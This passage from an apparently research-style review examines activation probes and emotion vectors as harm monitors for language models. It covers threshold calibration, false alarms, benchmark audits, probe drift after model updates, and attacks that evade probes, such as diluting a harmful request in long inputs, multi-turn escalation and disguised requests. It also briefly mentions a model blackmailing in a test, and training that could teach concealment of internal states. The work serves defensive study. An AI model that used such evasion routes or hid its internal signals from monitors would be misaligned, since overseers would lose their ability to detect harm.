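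Improving a detector at low false positive rates can lower its AUROC. Gao trained a probe to predict refusals with an objective that rewarded correct ranking only at false positive rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting the detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results and treats this as a demonstration. A version aimed at a 5% false positive rate made detection worse.

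Some researchers therefore report different measures. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate and a "log-space" AUROC, which gives false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as those from 1% to 10%.

A probe with a nearly perfect score may still be detecting the wrong cue. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that separated screens showing an attacker's instructions from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998. Harmless overlays, such as tips and marketing banners, scored barely higher than clean screens, with an AUROC of 0.537. However, these overlays differed from the attacks in the amount of text and in how much they resembled instructions, so the probe might still flag any prominent block of text.

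### What counts as one alarm

An operator also has to decide whether to measure the false positive rate per reading or per task. A monitor might read an agent's activations ten times during one task. If any reading raises an alarm, someone has to review the task, so the amount of review work depends on the share of tasks flagged rather than the share of readings.

Gao calls the thing on which an alarm uses up the budget the operational unit. It could be a request, a whole session, or all attempts at the same task. Suppose a harmless unit contains n readings, each with a false positive rate of p. If the readings are independent, the chance that none raises an alarm is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

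1 − (1 − p)^n

| Readings in one harmless unit | Chance of a false alarm if each reading has a 5% rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the operator would have to bring the rate per step down to about 0.5%.

Readings within a task are rarely independent. An alarming file name that stays in the transcript, for example, may raise all ten readings together. Suppose 5% of readings on harmless tasks are false alarms. If these always occur in all ten readings of a task together, the false-alarm rate per task is also 5%. If each occurs in a different task, the rate per task is the rate per reading times the number of readings, or 50%. An operator therefore has to measure the rate per task directly, because the rate per reading doesn't determine it.

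Compounding false alarms are a particular problem for an emotion vector because its readings change from phrase to phrase. A monitor that raised an alarm at any extreme token would have thousands of chances to raise a false one in a long reply.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

An operator usually sets a threshold by running the monitor on harmless cases and choosing a score that few of them exceed. With a small sample, the threshold can be badly wrong by chance. Suppose the operator has m harmless cases and sets the threshold at their highest score. The monitor's false positive rate will still be above 5% if all m cases fall outside the top 5% of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95^m. This probability is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59. The operator therefore needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no higher than 5%.

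Gao gives the general rule. For a false positive budget α and an accepted risk δ of being wrong, the operator needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a 10% budget requires at least 29 harmless cases, a 1% budget requires 299, and the 0.1% budget in the opening example requires 2,995. With only the minimum number of cases, the operator must use the highest score as the threshold. A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which catches more harm. With 100 cases, the operator can use the second-highest score for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for a 10% budget.

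The 59 cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case, however many readings they produce. The guarantee also holds only if future harmless cases come from the same population as the sample. It doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect anything. If there are too few cases, Gao's rule is to set no threshold, raise no alarms, and report a failure to calibrate rather than a false positive rate of zero.

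### Gao's audit of four benchmarks

Gao applied these rules to four prediction tasks. The first used high-stakes medical texts from McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, and the second used requests that a small Llama model might refuse. The third was the planted-instruction experiment described earlier, run in the AgentDojo test environment. The fourth was ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent operates customer-management software through a browser. Each task had a text-based predictor, a probe and a combination of the two. Gao fixed all thresholds before scoring the test cases.

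The table gives results for the combined monitors. At each setting, the first figure is the false positive rate on the test cases and the second is the detection rate.

| Task | Independent harmless cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | 5% setting | 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes texts | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
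| Planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |
| Failed browser tasks (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both settings, though Gao chose that figure and another operator might accept less. The monitor for high-stakes texts fell short because its small sample forced a very cautious threshold at the 5% setting, so it produced less than a fifth of the false alarms it was allowed. The refusal monitor had plenty of harmless cases, but some refused requests scored no higher than accepted ones. Removing the safety margin from the probe's threshold raised its detection at the 5% setting only from 72% to 75%. The browser monitor had only 23 harmless cases, too few even for a 10% threshold, which needs 29.

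A probe that averaged the agent's activations over everything it had read predicted, with an AUROC of 0.922, whether an attempt would carry out the planted instructions. But at its 5% setting it never raised an alarm, so it missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. At the 10% setting it caught four of them.

Part of this gap arises because the AUROC is calculated from individual attempts, whereas a case groups ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold has to exceed the highest harmless score among them. The agent often obeyed on some attempts and not on others, so 31 of the 82 cases counted as both harmful and harmless. Even so, an operator who had seen only the AUROC would have had no warning of the outcome.

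Other AgentDojo monitors had the opposite fault. A probe reading only the last token flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%) at its 10% setting. The text-based predictor and the combined monitor each flagged 15 (20%). The probe would have raised that many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, so the harmless cases evidently differed between the two sets. The text-based predictor failed in the same way, so this result is not a reason to read text instead of activations.

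A threshold can also lead to fewer refusals than planned. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their text-based systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. An operator can't tell from the sample alone whether the refusal rate will rise or fall, and so has to keep measuring it after launch.

A false alarm rate can be low overall but much higher for one group of users. At the 5% setting, the text-based predictor on AgentDojo flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace chat program. All the false alarms were in Slack cases.

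### The limits of the audit

The AgentDojo test had only 38 harmful cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Both agent tests used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the AgentDojo test covered one kind of attack.

The choice of ten attempts also affects the result. It suits a system that may retry a task, but a system that runs each task once would need its own threshold. Any single figure is also unreliable because there were so few cases. When Gao counted only one of the ten attempts per case, the text-based predictor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt.

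Gao analysed the high-stakes and refusal benchmarks when earlier results on them were already known. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data, though the monitor did about as well on the other 762. Gao did not measure the work needed to review alarms or the disruption from blocking harmless tasks. The study shows how a good ranking can fail to produce a usable alarm, but it can't show how often that happens because it used only four hand-picked tasks. It also did not include an emotion vector.

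### Harmless text that would raise a fear signal

No published study appears to give a false positive rate for an emotion vector used as a harm detector. The nearest figures are in *The Pain Axis*, which reports that its pain directions separate painful text from matched controls with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Those figures are for detecting pain rather than harm, and the paper sets no alarm threshold. The likely sources of false alarms therefore have to be inferred from what is known about the vectors.

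Fiction is the most obvious source of false alarms. Peiris notes that the same emotion representation becomes active whether the model is processing a fictional character's situation, the user's or its own. Hollowell's fear vectors also peaked on mentions of racing hearts, which are common in thrillers.

Health worries are probably more common. People ask chatbots about chest pain, lumps and whether they have taken too many tablets, and the painkiller experiment suggests that the reading rises as the danger becomes more serious. Messages from crime victims are rarer but may produce some of the highest readings. Safety work would also set off alarms, because people who write first-aid courses or moderate violent posts have to describe dangers in detail.

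A fear signal might also rise on an absorbing but safe task if it partly measures arousal. Peiris cites a result from the Mythos Preview system card in which emotion readings on the tasks the model preferred followed arousal more consistently than pleasantness.

Vocabulary alone may be enough to cause a false alarm. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context, could identify the emotion in a text. These averages reproduced much of the evidence that emotion concepts can be read from a model, and removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered their score by only about one point. The dose experiment shows that Claude's vectors respond to more than vocabulary, but a text full of words that often accompany fear could still score highly without describing any danger.

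A small share of such traffic can produce most of the false alarms. The numbers below are invented.

| Harmless conversations | Number in a million | Share flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening fiction | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Medical worry | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Safety work | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Crime victims | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Everything else | 954,000 | 0.05% | 477 |

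The monitor flags 1.2% of harmless conversations, and 96% of these false alarms come from less than 5% of the traffic. Crime victims have the highest false alarm rate. Raising the threshold would stop false alarms about medical worries before those about crime victims, because the victims' conversations produce higher readings. It would also miss any harmful request that produces a weaker threat signal than a burglary does.

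### Easy and hard harmless examples

The false positive rates of trained detectors also depend on the traffic. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports average rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for a probe applied to two models' responses, but the harmless material consisted of mathematics, programming and general questions. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested a text-based guardrail that wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts containing violent words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. These figures don't show which detector is better, because the detectors were tested on different material, and a false positive rate means little without a description of the harmless examples used to measure it.

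*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) estimates how many checks a probe would trigger if 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of normal tool outputs contained harmless instructions. At 10% and above, a probe trained on the paper's own data triggered the fewest checks in all but one comparison. In that comparison, the standard probe triggered fewer checks but also stopped fewer successful attacks.

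An operator who sets a threshold using one kind of difficult example may move the false alarms to another kind. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading harm from the activations of 15 open models. Their harmless prompts included 236 everyday instructions with a violent or criminal word added, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination", and 300 innocent requests wrapped in jailbreak language. For each model, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful prompts the monitor and the model each caught.

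When the threshold was set on the violent-sounding instructions alone, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of the innocent requests in jailbreak language, while the models refused only 4% of them. When the threshold was set on both kinds of harmless prompt together, the probe no longer caught more harmful prompts than the refusals did. Unlike an emotion vector, the probe was trained on many alarming but harmless requests, which probably taught it to ignore violent words.

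*Safety for Whom?* (2026) provides a broader list of 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including fiction, figures of speech, historical discussion and professional contexts. The prompts are meant for training models not to refuse on the basis of surface cues, but an operator could use similar ones to set a threshold. For a fear signal, the operator would also need prompts from frightened people asking for help, which the 18 types don't include.

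### Scoring a reading against its context

An operator might reduce these false alarms by comparing each reading with what is normal for that sort of conversation. If x is the reading, and harmless conversations in context c have an average of μ and a standard deviation of s, the relative score is

z = (x − μ) / s

Suppose fear readings for harmless text follow a bell curve, with an average of 1 for ordinary questions and 5 for thrillers, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A fixed threshold of 4 would flag about 84% of harmless thrillers. A threshold set 3 points above the average for each context would flag questions above 4 and thrillers above 8, which is about 0.1% of harmless cases in each context.

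That would remove many of the alarms about fiction, but it could also miss harmful requests. A user who asks for a working poison recipe inside a thriller might produce a reading of 6, which would trigger an alarm under the fixed threshold but not the relative one. The adjustment also wouldn't help with the polite letter defrauding pensioners, unless it happened to read as more fearful than other polite letters.

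Evidence suggests that harm probes owe much of their success to differences between contexts, which subtracting the normal level for a topic would remove. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and in a similar form, and Mishra and colleagues report that probes' AUROC on these pairs falls to between 0.59 and 0.69. If an emotion vector behaved similarly, the adjusted score would be fairer but would only weakly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

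The normal level is also hard to define. Zhang and colleagues ranked some 70,000 words by their effect on refusal in a small Qwen model. "Bomb" came at the 97th percentile when added to harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, and at the 70th when added to prompts it almost never refused. The ranking concerns refusal rather than fear, but it shows that a word's effect can depend on the surrounding text, so subtracting a fixed amount for each alarming word would not work well.

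A monitor could also compare a conversation with its own earlier turns and look for a sudden rise in the signal. This could suit an agent whose session has been calm for an hour. It would do little for the person reporting a burglary, because their first message is already frightening and the monitor has no earlier turns to compare it with.

Relative scoring also multiplies the number of harmless cases an operator needs. Certifying a 5% threshold separately in ten contexts takes at least 590 independent cases, and a 0.1% threshold takes 29,950. There are enough stories and medical questions to do this, but too few messages from people whose homes are being broken into, and a wrong threshold would harm those people most.

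## Attacks, unfamiliar inputs and retraining

An operator sets a monitor's threshold using one version of a model and a sample of its past traffic. Afterwards, users send inputs unlike that sample, attackers look for requests the monitor misses, and the developer releases a new version of the model. Most of the evidence on how well monitors work under these conditions comes from harm probes. Researchers have measured how training changes emotion readings, but nobody appears to have tested an emotion vector against attackers.

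### Inputs unlike the training examples

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes almost entirely on short prompts, then tested them on four less familiar kinds of attack. They made long inputs, of up to about a million tokens, by adding a harmful request to a large body of harmless code. The multi-turn attacks were conversations that started innocently and became malicious over several messages. The researchers also applied publicly available jailbreak techniques to short attacks, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to disguise harmful requests as a form of automated red teaming. The 3,175 training examples for most of the probes included only 41 multi-turn attacks, and no long inputs, jailbreaks or disguised requests.

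The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

| Detector | Long inputs | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Selected probe | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 5% | 32% | 11% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55% | 27% | 11% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 21% | 11% | 34% |

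The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose a harmful request takes up 300 tokens of a 900,000-token input, and those tokens score 10 while all the others score −1. The average is about −0.996, almost the same as the −1 for an entirely harmless input.

An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, but the standard version still missed 88% of the attacks in long inputs. If each token of the request counts 150 times as much as a harmless one, the request carries 82% of the weight in an input of 10,000 tokens, but only 5% in one of 900,000. The selected probe avoids this by using ten-token windows, so code elsewhere in the input can't dilute the request. An attention probe trained directly on long inputs missed about 1% of attacks, but training it was 22 times as expensive.

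On long inputs, the linear probe's main problem was how its readings were combined, not its direction. When Kramár and colleagues scored each input by the highest value of a running average instead of by the overall average, a linear probe missed only 2% of the long attacks. But it also flagged 14% of harmless long inputs and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A monitor using a fear vector would face the same tradeoff, since averaging could hide a brief danger in a long document, while taking the highest reading could flag a thriller because of its most frightening scene.

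On known jailbreaks, the selected probe did better than all three Gemini classifiers. It missed 2% of the jailbreak versions, compared with 9% of the plain short attacks. The jailbreak wording apparently made the probe more likely to flag a request. But Mishra and colleagues found that a probe can also flag many innocent requests written in jailbreak language, and Kramár and colleagues did not test any harmless requests of that kind.

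The better designs helped much less with disguised requests. The selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 48% for the linear probe and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the selected probe, although the two had missed the same share of short attacks. A cascade would catch only some of the attacks that the probe misses, because those it scores as clearly harmless never reach Gemini.

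Attacks or training aimed at a monitor can reduce what its probes detect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Cunningham and colleagues report the most favourable result under attack, for a production system that combines a probe with a text classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no hired attacker found a method that drew out answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Hired attackers also found no such method against their earlier cascade, which used only text classifiers. But experts working outside that programme did find methods that worked across the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The newer system's result may therefore depend partly on who attacked it, and it does not show how well the probe would do alone.

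### Probes after a model update

A text classifier stays the same when a developer updates the model it monitors. A probe reads that model's activations, so an update can change the probe's scores even on the same inputs.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models and tested them, without retraining, after twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most about 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

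A small drop in AUROC could accompany a large drop in detection rate. Across all updates, the AUROC of Duan's harmfulness probes fell by a median of 0.024, but their detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. For the high-stakes probes, the median drops were 0.014 and about 12 percentage points.

An old threshold can also fail even when the probe still ranks requests well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while they switched to another public version of the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts instead of about 10,000. AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks requests,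 never changed by more than 0.006, so an operator who checked only AUROC would not notice the problem.

A uniform shift in scores could produce this result. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their average, so 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every harmful and harmless score by 1.3, the threshold is 1.03 above the new harmless average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the prompts hasn't changed. In the real comparisons, the spread of the scores also changed, and Shire and Kim needed the changes in both average and spread to account for most of the movement.

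The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The operator can correct the rate by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold from their scores. In the nine comparisons of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold does not restore any detection that the probe has lost, and the operator can measure that loss only with harmful examples.

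Another repair, called realignment, uses unlabelled text to learn how the new model's activations correspond to the old model's, then converts the new activations to the old form before the probe reads them. It repaired all 111 damaged probes in one of Duan's tests, although a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one form of realignment kept the AUROC high but left the false positive rate too high or too low by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case they tested. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to reset its threshold.

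### How post-training moves emotion readings

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, taking readings at the colon before the reply. Across the emotions, the two versions' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones, such as one asking how Claude feels about Anthropic withdrawing it from service.

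Post-training raised the readings for emotions such as "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable", and lowered them for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The researchers describe this as a move towards lower arousal and lower valence. The readings changed in much the same way on neutral and challenging prompts (a correlation of 0.90), though somewhat more on the challenging ones.

It is unclear from these figures which way the fear reading would move. Fear is unpleasant and intense, so a shift towards unpleasant emotions might raise the reading, while a shift towards low arousal might lower it. Either change could make a fixed threshold unreliable. In the toy painkiller example, the safe dose gives a reading of 1 and the dangerous dose 4, and a threshold of 3 separates them. If training lowers both readings by 1.5, the dangerous dose reads 2.5 and raises no alarm. If training raises both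 by 2.5, the safe dose reads 3.5 and causes a false alarm. The readings stay 3 apart in both cases, so resetting the threshold on harmless messages would solve the problem. This would work less well if training also changed how strongly the reading responds to danger.

The direction of the shift also varies between models. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, made a similar comparison on neutral dialogues in three sizes of Gemma 2. In the largest, post-training raised the readings for "nervous", "anxious", "uneasy" and "unnerved", and lowered several related to guilt and nostalgia. An alarm based on anxiety readings would therefore have come closer to going off on text in which nothing frightening happens. The changes in the largest model were only weakly correlated with those in the two smaller ones (0.23 and 0.17), and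 at most weakly related to those in Claude.

The emotion vectors' positions relative to one another hardly changed in any of the three model sizes. Even if a developer confirms after an update that fear is still close to panic and far from joy, the detector's threshold may no longer work.

Where the monitor takes its reading may matter too. In Claude, the changes were larger in later layers, which fits the earlier evidence that readings at the colon reflect the tone of the coming reply, which post-training is meant to change. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related pattern for information about a text's authorship. Probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they were applied to the tokens of the text itself. At the last position before the answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than the matching base-model probes in four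 of six model families. If fear behaves similarly, a reading taken on the user's words might survive retraining better than one taken at the colon.

### Training for calm

Developers have good reasons to make a model calmer. Steering Claude towards calm stopped it from blackmailing anyone in the test described earlier, and few users want an assistant that panics. But Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising a model for showing negative emotion may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. They add that this concealment could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty.

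Quite different changes inside the model could therefore produce a calm reply. An operator could start to tell them apart by comparing the old fear vector with a new one extracted from the retrained model.

| What training changed | Reading on the old fear vector | Reading on a new fear vector |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents less fear | Low | Low |
| Only the wording of its replies | High | High |
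| The direction along which it represents fear | Low | High |

If training changes only the model's wording, an internal monitor becomes more valuable, because the activations still carry a signal that no longer appears in the text. If training moves the direction that the monitor reads, the old monitor stops detecting fear even though the model still represents it.

The best evidence on what happens in practice concerns frustration in Google's Gemma 3 27B. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A second model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70% of Gemma's conversations had scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for non-Google models. Post-training had increased this distress in Gemma but reduced it in the Qwen and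 OLMo models, which is another reason not to assume that post-training always reduces distress.

The researchers then trained Gemma to prefer calm replies over frustrated ones, using 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The average share of replies scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the drop extended to questions unlike the puzzles.

Training seemed to reduce Gemma's internal signs of frustration as well as the frustration in its replies. The researchers estimated emotion in the middle layers from logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and found much lower levels after training, even when both versions processed the same highly frustrated replies. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all layers, but training only the layers from 40 onwards did not work. If training changed only the final wording, it would probably not need those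 earlier layers.

This is evidence against concealment, but only for one emotion in one model. It does not completely rule out that the emotion moved to another direction, since the logit measure could miss a representation that no longer favours emotional words. The trained model could also still express frustration. When the researchers made it continue from the middle of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher. Soligo and colleagues warn that hidden emotions could become a greater concern in more capable models, which may be better at managing what they express.

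Successfully training a model to stay calm weakens a fear-based alarm, even if the model conceals nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues, who proposed monitoring for extreme readings, also discuss training models to stay composed under pressure. The more this training lowers the readings, the less often the monitor will raise an alarm, including when it should. Sofroniew and colleagues also note that a model with all its negative emotion representations suppressed might fail to recognise a worrying situation. The operator would then lose some of the model's judgement as well as the alarm.

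A developer might avoid part of this conflict by training one signal and monitoring another. Claude has nearly separate directions for the speaker's emotion and the other party's, so training could in principle keep the model's own fear low while it writes and leave the direction that responds to a frightened user unchanged. Nobody has tested whether training can separate the two signals this way. Monitoring the user's fear might also miss the cheerful user with the overdose, who is not frightened.

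### Signals a model needs

Training arguably will not easily remove a danger signal. A model that gives good medical advice has to distinguish 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol from 8,000, so its activations must carry that distinction somewhere. Training that erased the distinction would also make the model's advice worse.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides the most direct support. The researchers trained models to behave better using scores from harm and dishonesty probes. Training against a fixed probe improved its scores, but the unwanted behaviour continued. The behaviour also improved when they kept updating the probe as the model changed. Afterwards, a newly trained probe could detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as a probe on the original model. Duan similarly found that probes retrained on the updated models recovered most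 of the lost performance.

Training can also remove the information that a probe reads. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes two problems. In the first, probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, but realignment restored them, so the information had only moved. In the second, training pushed a model's activations to resemble a reconstruction of themselves, which removed content that the reconstruction did not capture. Freshly trained probes lost accuracy too, so a better probe could not have recovered that content. That training objective is unusual, but the result shows that probes depend on the model's training to preserve the information.

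The argument also supports harm probes more strongly than emotion vectors. To warn a user about an overdose, a model needs to represent that the dose is dangerous, but it may not need to represent terror. It needs emotion concepts to write stories and understand people, which is a reason to expect training to preserve the fear vector, but not to expect the vector to stay active whenever the model recognises a danger. Calming Gemma reduced its internal signs of negative emotion without lowering its score on a test of emotional understanding. A model can evidently keep its knowledge of emotions while the readings a monitor would depend on weaken.

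An operator can rebuild either kind of detector by running the saved stories or labelled requests through the retrained model. For a fear vector, the operator would also have to check that the reading still rises with danger, which they could do by repeating the painkiller test before and after training the model to be calm. If the retrained model still warned the user about 8,000 milligrams but a newly extracted fear vector gave the same reading at both doses, the vector would no longer detect the danger, even though the model could still identify it.
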